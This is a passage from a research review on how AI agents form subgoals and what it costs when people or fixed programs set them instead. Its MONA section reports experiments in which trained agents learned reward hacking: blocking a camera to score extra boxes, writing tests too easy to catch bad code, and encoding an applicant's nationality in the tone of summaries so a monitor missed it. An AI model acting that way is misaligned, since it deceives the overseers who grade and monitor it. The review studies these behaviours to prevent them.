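Suppose pushing a door opens it half the time, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The error in the estimated probability that the door opens is at most about 0.25 for goals of up to 10 steps, and about 0.024 for goals of up to 1,000 steps. An agent that does well on long goals must therefore have accurate information about how its world works, even if nobody gave it a model.

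The proof extracts this information by making the agent choose between two goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that is easy to follow. Suppose a push opens the door 70% of the time. The agent has to choose between succeeding exactly r times in 10 pushes and exactly r + 1 times, and its first action reveals its choice. The better choice is r + 1 successes when r is 6 or less, and r successes when r is 7 or more. The switch at r = 7 gives an estimated success rate of 7.5/11, or about 0.68, close to the true 0.70.

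Lu and colleagues object that no realistic agent meets a standard like this for every goal. They prove that if goals can be long enough, any imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal must fall below the standard on some goal. They therefore test the agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. For the door that opens half the time, with the same 10 steps and 90% standard, their limit on the error is about 0.09. But their procedure checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

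The original proof requires less than its stated condition, since it uses only n of the possible goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even though their agents failed some goals completely.

A world model only predicts what would follow from an action, and predicting an outcome is different from adopting it as a subgoal. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The goals in the theorem already list their steps in order, so an agent could meet the conditions even if someone else supplied every subgoal.

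But a world model provides much of what an agent needs to form subgoals. Given a final goal and a good enough model, the agent can search for intermediate states that lead to the goal. Richens and colleagues found that agents whose goals must all be achieved by their very next action are an exception, because they can be optimal without learning the transition probabilities. But something else then has to connect their single steps into a longer task.

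### Can designers leave subgoals out?

The Sokoban agent assigned boxes to targets and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance, though neither design included a component for doing so. A rule against subgoal modules would not have prevented either behavior. Developers who want an agent without self-generated subgoals have to examine the trained network as well as the design.

Internal subgoals aren't inevitable, since Gemma-2-2B completed its couplet without any that Nainani and colleagues could find. A model writing a rhyme can improvise because it can look back at the first line when it needs to. Improvising works less well in Sokoban, where the agent benefits from working out the consequences of a push before making it. If Hanna and Ameisen are right that models plan only when simpler methods aren't enough, internal subgoals are most likely to form in long tasks where mistakes have serious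 consequences. People also particularly want capable agents for those tasks.

The subgoals are also hard to find, because probes test only for concepts that researchers thought of. Nobody could list every intermediate result in advance for an agent that can do almost any office job. Methods that don't need such a list still miss a lot, as Lindsey and colleagues' success rate shows.

Removing a subgoal may also reduce competence. The Qwen models became worse at choosing "an" when the researchers switched off the planned word, and the sorting program failed without its planned number. These are small examples, and switching off anything a trained network relies on is likely to hurt its performance. A fairer test would discourage plan representations throughout training, then check whether the agent still solves the same levels or has found another way to store its plans.

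Developers may be able to redirect an agent's internal subgoals without removing them. Bush and colleagues changed their agent's route in up to 98.8% of attempts, and it still solved the level. This control requires finding the right representation first, and they demonstrated it only in levels they had designed to test it.

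## What do written subgoals add to language models?

Language models often write their subgoals down, which makes those subgoals much easier to study than ones hidden in a network's activity. Suppose someone asks a model to open the first item on their to-do list on GitLab, a website for managing code. The model can set subgoals in at least three ways:

- **In its reasoning.** Just before it clicks, it writes something like "I need to log in first."
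- **In a plan made before acting.** It writes "log in, go to the to-do page, read the list, open the first item" and then starts.
- **In a list it revises.** It ticks off "log in" once it sees the right page, and changes the remaining steps if the site doesn't look as it expected.

A language model writes text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of its input. A written subgoal can therefore influence actions many steps later, although it may also have no effect. Researchers can test this by deleting, replacing or adding a subgoal and comparing the results.

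### Reasoning habits in a number game

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied written reasoning in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

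The researchers suspected that Qwen already had better reasoning habits, so they counted four of them in the models' text:

- **Backtracking** means giving up on an approach that isn't working.
- **Verification** means checking a result, for example by comparing it with the target.
- **Subgoal setting** means proposing an intermediate step, such as "first make 8".
- **Backward chaining** means working back from the target: "32 is 4 × 8, so I need an 8."

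Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama. To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits. They trained Llama briefly on 1,000 of these, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they displayed the habits.

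Extra text without the habits didn't help. Llama stayed at about 30–35% in two controls, one where the examples had no reasoning and one where they had placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. Llama also received further training on ordinary mathematical documents, rewritten as questions, reasoning and answers. It caught up with Qwen when the documents were rich in the four habits, but improved little when they contained few of them.

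Subgoal setting seems to have been one of the less important habits. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Llama also improved substantially after training on examples that contained only backtracking, which Claude had written under instructions not to set subgoals. So a model can get much better at Countdown without examples of written subgoals. But every set of examples included backtracking, so the study can't show what subgoal setting would have achieved by itself.

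A model that writes fewer subgoals may still be using them. Late in training, Qwen often stopped writing out its checks and tried one solution after another until it found the right one. Subgoals might disappear from the text in the same way, and the counts cover only what the models wrote.

Countdown is also unusually easy to solve by trial and error. With four numbers, there are at most 3,888 ways to combine them two at a time, and many give the same result. The models didn't have room to write out all of these, but a few sensible guesses cover a useful share, and a wrong guess only uses up some text. An agent that submits the wrong form on a website, by contrast, may not be able to undo it. Gandhi and colleagues expect the most useful habits to depend on the task. Their result counts against the claim that every hard problem requires written subgoals, but it provides little evidence about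 tasks with hundreds of steps.

### Checklists and milestones on websites

Web tasks are a better test because an agent can lose track of what it is doing. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on sites such as online shops, maps and GitLab. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a few examples and had it write a list of subgoals for each task. As it worked, the model repeatedly checked which subgoals it had achieved, whether it had finished the current one, and what remained.

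Having Gemini write a list of subgoals and regularly review its progress raised its success rate from 23.0% to 32.1%, or about 15 more tasks. It got stuck partway in 40% of runs, down from 48%, usually by repeating the same actions. The same model wrote and pursued the subgoals, so they were self-generated. However, the reviews might have helped without the list. A test in which Gemini reviewed only its progress towards the final goal could have separated the two effects.

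Another experiment used subgoals to train a much smaller model, Gemma 3, which has 12 billion parameters. Its success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0%, but most of that gain came from training that didn't use subgoals. Learning to imitate successful runs raised the rate to 30.9%, and reinforcement learning without subgoals raised it to about 35%. Adding rewards for reaching subgoals contributed the last 8 points.

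Gemma didn't write these milestones. Gemini wrote them and judged when a run had reached each one. A separate network then learned to estimate progress P, from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. The reward for an action that leads from state s to state s′ became

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the ordinary reward for finishing the task and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a task has three milestones, and the agent reaches one after two steps and another after four. Its progress is then 0.33 after step two, 0.50 after step three and 0.67 after step four. The fourth action earns a bonus of 0.17α straight away, even if the task takes many more steps.

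The trained Gemma acts on the user's instruction and the task history, without a list of milestones. Like the flat maze agents that learned from intermediate states, it benefited from subgoals in training and then worked without them. On these tasks, the small trained model scored 43.0%, compared with 32.1% for the larger Gemini with its self-written checklist.

Not all of the milestones were necessary. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of runs and found that only about 60% of the successful ones had completed every milestone. In some of the others, the agent had found another route. A subgoal can therefore be a useful sign of progress even if the agent could have succeeded without it.

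### Do stronger models gain less?

If written subgoals mainly make up for a model's weaknesses, they should become less useful as models improve. Two studies tested plans on models of different strengths.

*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLET, in which a separate planner with 8 billion parameters writes a plan for each task and another model carries it out. The acting model therefore receives its subgoals from outside, although no person writes them. During training, the planner earned a reward when its plan improved the result, and the reward was multiplied by 1.2 for each step the plan saved. A plan that cut a task from 12 steps to 10 would earn 1.2² = 1.44. The researchers tested each plan on a weak and a strong version of the same model, so that the planner wouldn't get credit for tasks that a capable model could do anyway.

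In *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026), the acting model writes its own list of four subgoals before its first action and can't change them afterwards. At every step, it names its current subgoal and compares its situation with that subgoal. The baseline, ReflAct, compares its situation with the final goal instead.

Both studies used ALFWorld, which has text-based household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which has simulated science experiments. Si and colleagues also used an online shopping test, and their figures below are averages over all three. The last column shows the gain as a share of the largest gain possible, since a model that scores 90 can gain at most 10 points.

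| Study and tasks | Acting model | Without subgoals | With subgoals | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, average | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 59.4 | 33% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 27% |
| | GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 23% |
| Jung and Jung, ALFWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.8 | 50.7 | 23% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 62.7 | 72.4 | 26% |
| | GPT-4o | 89.6 | 90.3 | 7% |
| Jung and Jung, ScienceWorld | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 | 33.6 | 11% |
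| | GPT-4o-mini | 40.3 | 45.0 | 8% |
| | GPT-4o | 55.5 | 64.0 | 19% |

Stronger models gained fewer points in the EAGLET tests and on ALFWorld, partly because they had less room to improve. GPT-5 gained less than a fifth as many points as Llama from EAGLET's plans, but its share of the possible gain was about two-thirds of Llama's. On ScienceWorld, where even GPT-4o had plenty of room to improve, it gained slightly more than Llama, though the difference is too small to mean much. GPT-4o's improvement on ALFWorld was only one extra success in 134 attempts.

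These results don't support a simple rule that capable models don't benefit from written subgoals. We also can't infer much from them about the best models of late 2026, which are far stronger than GPT-5 and would probably finish most of these tasks without help. To find out whether written subgoals still help these newer models, researchers would need to run the same comparison on tasks the models often fail.

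The source of the plan matters too. On ALFWorld, GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 without a plan, 79.5 with its own plan, and 84.0 with a plan from EAGLET, a small planner trained on this kind of task. Because of that training, EAGLET's plans probably contained knowledge that GPT-4.1 lacked. GPT-4.1's own subgoals raised its score about half as much as EAGLET's did.

Training the acting model improved its scores more than giving it written plans did. With reinforcement learning and no separate plan, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 82.8 across the three benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the untrained Llama with EAGLET's plans. Adding the plans to the trained Llama raised its average to 87.6. Training could therefore provide most of the benefit of plans, and a good deal more. But the trained model still wrote some reasoning before acting, so it may have set subgoals of its own.

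### Using a plan and getting it right

In Jung and Jung's tests on ScienceWorld, Llama gained more from being told how to use its subgoals than from just having them. The full method gave the model four subgoals and instructed it to work out which one was active and compare its situation with that subgoal. Llama gained 8.0 points with this method, and the share of its actions that the simulator rejected fell from 43% to 30%. When it had the subgoals but still compared its progress with the final goal, it gained only 1.9 points.

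Another method, which has the model plan at the start but never compare its progress with the plan, did worse still. Llama's success rate with this method was 11.8%, slightly below the 13.3% it achieved when it acted without written reasoning.

The benefit also depended on the task. Boiling a substance requires several actions in the right order, and Llama's success rate rose from 0% to 56% when it used subgoals instead of reasoning only about the final goal. On questions about which animals live longest, which take only two actions, subgoals lowered its success rate from 67% to 53%. The planner had to write four subgoals for every task, even when two would have been enough.

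Some plans left out a necessary step. For a melting task, a plan might include the subgoal "change its state to liquid", which restates the task without mentioning heat. Llama earned partial credit on 14 of 18 melting and freezing tasks and completed none. Jung and Jung also tried a planner that compared different plans, using up to 42 model calls. It did worse than the simple planner with every model on every benchmark, because comparing plans doesn't help if they all omit the same step. Telling the planner to include the necessary operations raised GPT-4o's success on tasks of this kind by up to 16.7 points. In that case the model still wrote the subgoals, but people had supplied an important part of their content.

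Models can also invent steps that their world doesn't allow. In Minecraft, an iron nugget requires an iron ingot, which the player can get only by smelting. *Experience-Based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters missed some requirements and listed items that don't exist. When told that a plan had failed, it often repeated the mistake.

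Their agent, XENON, therefore keeps its list of requirements outside the model. It counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded or failed for each item. If all three keep failing, it concludes that the list of required items is wrong and replaces it with one based on similar items it has already obtained. With this correction, XENON did better with the small model than earlier agents did with much larger ones. The subgoals still come from the agent, but its experience and a fixed program determine much of what they contain.

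In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Teng and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in Crafter, a simpler survival game. They give the planner a map of which subgoals depend on which, drawn from the game's code and the paper that introduced the game. For example, the player must collect wood and place a table before making a wooden sword. One model proposes plans, another criticises them, and a third revises them, because a model that checks its own plan tends to miss errors. In both games, the models wrote subgoals easily but had trouble identifying which ones would work.

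### Lemmas in formal proofs

Formal theorem proving gives a model a more reliable way to check its subgoals. A lemma is a smaller result that helps prove a theorem, so it is a subgoal. A model can write several lemmas in a formal language, prove the theorem assuming they hold, and then try to prove each one. Software called a proof checker confirms every completed part. A whole-proof system instead writes the entire proof in one attempt.

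Lemmas might help because they let the checker approve a proof one part at a time. Suppose a proof has five parts and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If it has to get all five right in the same attempt, it needs 32 attempts on average, which means writing about 160 parts. If the checker can approve each part separately, the model needs about two tries per part, or 10 parts in all.

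This assumes the model has found five useful lemmas. A proposed lemma might be false, or as hard to prove as the theorem, and the checker can't identify in advance which lemmas are worth trying. The exponential saving in Sonoda and colleagues' comparison came from reusing lemmas, which this example doesn't involve.

Lemma-based and whole-proof systems also differ less than their names suggest, because a whole-proof model can state and prove lemmas inside a single long proof. The main difference is then whether the system saves finished lemmas and retries failed ones separately. If a lemma-based system did better, that would show the value of checking and storing intermediate results, not that the whole-proof system had no subgoals. A fair test would run the same model in both settings and count the computation spent on failed lemmas.

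### How much planning do current agents do?

The strongest public models now complete much longer tasks than those in the planning studies. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and estimating the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It introduced this measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by November METR had added tasks that take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,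 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results and concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. According to METR, agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

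The model seems to do most of the planning in these runs. METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and passes messages between it and the computer. Some scaffolds are simple, such as ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing its reasoning and acting. Others are coding assistants such as Claude Code or Codex. People choose the scaffold and adjust it on a separate set of tasks. In the scored runs, the agent gets a well-specified task and works through many steps until it finishes or reaches its limit on time or text. This describes METR's earlier tasks, but the newer ones probably leave at least as much to the model.

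People would also find it hard to write out the subgoals in advance. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem, so a list of four subgoals fixed at the start would soon be out of date.

The results are therefore good evidence that models can work out intermediate steps for long tasks. They don't show that written subgoals are necessary, since METR didn't compare the agents with versions that couldn't set any. The models also remain weaker when success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A coding agent can run a program to check whether its repair worked, but an agent designing a test has to judge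 for itself whether each step improved the test.

A more drastic experiment removes all written reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT), and makes the model answer straight away. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured the time horizon under this restriction, meaning how long people take on questions that a model answers correctly half the time. They found that it has doubled roughly every year and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

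The difference between half an hour and METR's much longer horizons can't simply be credited to written planning, because the tasks are different and METR's agents can also run programs, see the results and try again. Banning written reasoning removes calculations, checks and notes along with subgoals, so it can't isolate what the subgoals contribute.

The rapid growth suggests that models depend less and less on writing for tasks of a given length. Stopping a model from writing subgoals might therefore reduce its competence less than it once did, but the model could still plan internally. Developers would then find it harder to notice dangerous plans, as Ward and colleagues point out.

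## What does it cost when people or fixed programs set the subgoals?

Developers who don't want an agent to choose its own subgoals can write a fixed sequence of steps, have a person approve the agent's plan, or have a program cut the task into tiny pieces. They can also change the training so that a step earns reward only if an overseer expects it to be useful.

When people or fixed programs set the subgoals, the agent may do worse on the same task, and people may have to do work that an agent choosing its own subgoals would have done itself. More detailed instructions may improve the agent's results but take longer to write.

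### A fixed workflow for fixing bugs

Many direct comparisons use SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests in open-source Python projects. A system receives a report or request along with the project's code and has to write a patch, or set of code changes. The benchmark then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 that people have checked.

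In 2024, many systems gave a language model tools for searching, editing and running code and let it decide what to do next. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the model needed this freedom. Their system follows the same steps for every report:

1. **Locate.** The model sees a list of the project's files and picks the suspicious ones. It then narrows these down to particular functions and finally to the places to edit.
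2. **Repair.** The model writes several candidate patches for those places.
3. **Validate.** The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The program runs them along with the project's existing tests, ranks the patches and submits the best one.

Agentless solved 32% of SWE-bench Lite for about $0.70 per problem, the best result among open-source systems at the time. Xia and colleagues argue that the 2024 agents that chose their own actions were easily confused by the number of options. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, and an early mistake could affect everything that followed.

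### How the gap changed as models improved

The table compares fixed workflows with free agents on SWE-bench Verified. It gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Fixed workflow | Free agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 23.2 |
| o3-mini | 39 | 61 |
| Kimi-Dev, one patch and one test | 48.0 | 48.6 |
| Kimi-Dev, 40 patches and 40 tests | 60.4 | not applicable |

The GPT-4o figures come from a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and the free agent in that row is SWE-agent. Another agent, AutoCodeRover, lets the model choose its own searches but gives it tools designed for finding code. AutoCodeRover scored 38.4% with GPT-4o, almost as high as Agentless, so SWE-agent's low score may be due more to its tools than to its freedom.

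By early 2025, the order had reversed for o3-mini. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reports 39% with Agentless and 61% with tools that let the model edit and debug repeatedly. The two runs used slightly different versions of the model and different numbers of tries, but this probably doesn't explain a 22-point gap.

Kimi-Dev's best score came from a fixed workflow, but that score depended on extra attempts. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the model write 40 patches and 40 tests for each problem, then chose the patch with the best test results. With one patch and one test, the workflow did no better than the agent without a fixed workflow.

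Yang and colleagues first trained the model on the separate skills of finding files, repairing code and writing tests. A program can check each repair or test immediately, whereas a free agent may act for dozens of turns before it gets any reward. The model then needed only about 5,000 recorded runs to learn to work as a free agent. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also uses a version of the Agentless workflow, so that reinforcement learning can focus on writing patches. A fixed workflow can therefore be useful in training even if the finished agent doesn't follow one.

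By November 2026, free agents were solving most of SWE-bench Verified. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), 18 models running in the same coding assistant solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of it. There were no matching runs in a fixed workflow, so these scores don't show how much the freedom contributed. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) warns that benchmark scores reflect the model's ability, the prompts and settings such as spending limits, as well as the system's design.

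*OmniCode* (2026) avoids part of this problem by testing SWE-agent and Aider with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Aider follows a more fixed sequence of steps. SWE-agent did better in most programming languages and on most types of task, but Aider remained competitive on simpler tasks that needed less trial and error.

A light restriction can even help. In *XFlow* (2026), an unrestricted agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 79.8% when a program enforced good working habits, such as running the relevant tests. Developers can request the same habits in a prompt, but an agent may stop following it during a long run.

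### An obstacle that nobody planned for

Suppose customers of an online shop report that their invoices show the wrong date. In a fixed workflow, the model picks the invoice file from a list of files, finds the function that prints the date, and writes ten patches for it. It also writes a test that checks that an order placed on 3 May produces an invoice dated 3 May.

Every patch to the invoice code fails the test, because a settings file gives the wrong time zone and the date is already wrong when it reaches that code. The workflow has no step for going back to look elsewhere, so the program submits the highest-ranked patch, which doesn't fix the bug.

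A free agent might start with the same wrong guess. But when its patch fails, it can print the date at several points in the program and see that the error starts earlier. It then sets a new subgoal, "find out where the shop gets its time zone". This leads it to the settings file. It corrects the time zone there and runs the test again.

The workflow's designers could add a rule that sends the model back to the locating step whenever every patch fails. That would be enough for this bug, but the next one might require installing a missing library or asking the customer a question. Each new rule covers only an obstacle that someone has thought of. An agent that is free to set its own subgoals carries a different risk, since it might rewrite parts of the invoice code that were working.

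### When people write the tests

Restricting agents can greatly improve results when people specify exactly what a correct repair must do. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow that starts from human-written tests. One sub-agent, a model with a narrow job and a few tools, explores the code and proposes a patch. Other sub-agents each debug one failing test and write a report. The program then sends the reports back for another attempt. The program fixes the order of these steps, but each sub-agent chooses which files to read.

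The researchers compared several systems on SWE-bench Lite, giving all of them the human-written tests and the same model, GPT-4.1.

| System | What chooses the next stage? | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDFlow | Fixed program | 88.8% | $1.51 |
| Agentless | Fixed program | 61.0% | $0.53 |
| SWE-agent | Model | 49.0% | $0.89 |
| OpenHands | Model | 47.8% | $1.32 |

Both fixed workflows beat both free agents, but the comparison somewhat favours the workflows. Han and colleagues designed TDFlow for this kind of task and ran the other systems with default settings. Agentless could also try up to 40 patches against the tests.

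The benchmark normally hides these tests and uses them for grading, so every system had the tests it would be graded on. To find out how much this mattered, Han and colleagues ran TDFlow on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 doing the repairs. It solved 94.3% of the problems with human-written tests, but only 68.0% when another model wrote the tests. On the problems where all the model's tests were sound, it solved 93.3%. The fixed steps were enough for nearly every repair, and most failures came from tests that didn't capture the bug.

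Good tests take human time. Han and colleagues cite two studies in which writing tests first increased development time, by 16% in one and by up to 35% in the other. People also have to write new tests for each problem, whereas they can reuse a workflow. If a workflow takes 200 hours to build and then handles 10,000 bugs, it requires just over a minute of human work per bug, whereas writing a test for each bug might take 20 minutes.

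### Plans that a person approves

An agent can also write its own plan and wait for a person to accept, edit or reject it. The agent still generates subgoals, but it can't act on them until someone has reviewed them.

Having a person approve the plan works well only while the plan stays valid. For the invoice bug, a person might approve "correct the date function, then run the test". If the test fails, the agent needs a new plan. Either the person must be available throughout the job to approve changes, or the agent must change the plan itself and act on subgoals that nobody approved.

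Waiting for approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as agents get faster. The writer Gwern makes this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* using Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. Suppose an agent works for 50 minutes and a person spends 10 minutes reviewing its plan. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes instead of 60, and review accounts for two-thirds of it. Even if the agent worked instantly, the 10-minute review would remain, so the job would be only six times faster.

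Chess gives some idea of how human approval affects the quality of decisions. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly help prepare opening moves.

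Human approval of moves therefore stopped helping once the programs were much better at chess than the people. But everyone in a chess game agrees on the goal. Someone who reviews an agent's plan to reorganise a company's files may know things about what the company wants that the agent doesn't. That knowledge can remain useful even if the agent is much better at carrying out the plan.

The reviewer also has to keep paying attention. Gwern argues that people check less as they come to trust a system, and that a summary may leave out an important drawback. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that coding agents can replace human inspection of code. If people approve plans without reading them closely, their review still delays the work but provides little control.

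### A million steps, one at a time

A stricter approach gives the model steps so small that it has almost nothing to plan. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

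Earlier tests had found that language models writing out the whole solution could usually manage five or six discs but failed with more. Even a low error rate can cause this, because errors accumulate over many moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has about a 37% chance of making 1,000 correct moves in a row, and practically no chance of making a million.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, asks for each move separately:

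1. The program gives the model the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position it leads to.
3. The program discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these are more likely to be wrong.
4. It keeps collecting answers until one is k votes ahead of every other.
5. The winning position becomes the input for the next step.

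Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. The chance of completing s steps without an error is then

P(success) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s)

If p is 0.999 and the task has a million steps, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of success, and a lead of three gives about 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

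The steps must be small because votes count only if the answers match. If each answer covered m moves, the cost would grow roughly in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. With p at 0.999, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and asking for 10,000 by about 22,000.

MAKER solved the 20-disc puzzle without a wrong move. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and required a three-vote lead for each step. Voting settled most steps quickly, but one took 18 rounds.

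The restricted system did much better than models that write out every move in one go, but a free agent that could run code might solve the puzzle with a short program. Meyerson and colleagues accept that such programs exist and say they chose the puzzle to study whether models can carry out very long tasks. Their result is strong evidence that small steps and voting can control errors, but it doesn't show that the restricted system is better than a free agent with ordinary tools.

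People also supplied the strategy and decided that each step should be one move. This took little work because the same few instructions apply to all million moves. Fixing the invoice bug mostly involves deciding where to look next, and nobody can write that instruction in advance. Voting would also fail if the model's most common answer were wrong, as it might be when every clue points to the invoice file.

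Meyerson and colleagues also tried having models break large multiplications into simpler ones and vote on the best way to split them, and they describe the early results as promising. If this works more widely, people will have less to write, but the system will again be generating its own subgoals. It might still be easier to control than a single agent working freely, because each model call gets only a small part of the task and can affect little else.

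### Rewarding each step by an overseer's judgement

Developers can also restrict what an agent learns without specifying its steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. This lets an agent learn useful long plans, but also multi-step reward hacking, in which a series of actions earns a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the credit for later rewards. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its training is short-sighted, while the overseer looks ahead. Instead of the discounted sum of rewards, MONA maximises

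r_t + A_t

Here r_t is the immediate reward, and A_t is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. OpenAI Five's shaped rewards also arrived early, but that system still learned to maximise their sum over time.

One test environment is a small grid where an agent should push a single box into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view and push in two. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25, the honest route earns 0.90 points and the trick earns 1.75, so ordinary training favours the trick. With MONA, blocking the camera earns no approval, and the extra point comes too late to count towards the reward for that step.

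In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) analysed the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents on this task. The ordinary agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never used the trick and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model:

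- **Writing tests and code.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem, then earned reward if its code passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were too easy to reveal bad code. With MONA it earned less reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the new text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor missed. With MONA, it did about as well as it could without using nationality.

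Farquhar and colleagues built all three environments to reward cheating, so the results favour MONA. When the reward is accurate, MONA may make an agent worse by preventing it from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, a leading player, that baffled experts at the time but later looked brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and is meant for much more capable ones.

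The other drawback is the overseer's work, which can be as simple as writing a rule in advance or as demanding as a research project on whether one step is wise. Letting the overseer observe outcomes would make the judgement easier, but it can bring the cheating back. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions a frozen model made from each summary, the agent learned to signal nationality to that model instead.

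Heath tried to save labour by training a classifier to act as the overseer. The best agent trained this way never used the camera trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may have needed more training.

MONA only removes the incentive to learn schemes that work by increasing later rewards. An agent can still form subgoals. It may learn to write a good test before it writes code because the overseer approves of that step. It may also plan in ways that training never rewarded, and it can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers.

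### Will people accept these restrictions?

Gwern argues that people mostly won't set an AI's subgoals themselves, because users want results, not advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination. A company that makes its AI wait for human approval will lose business to one that doesn't, unless the autonomous AI is considerably worse in other ways.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a model that divides a task among up to 100 sub-agents "without any predefined subagents or workflow". The company reports that this is up to 4.5 times faster than using one agent. Much of that gain would disappear if a person had to approve each sub-agent's plan.

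Gwern also argues that a system becomes more intelligent when it is free to choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always decide not to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a system that only gives advice.

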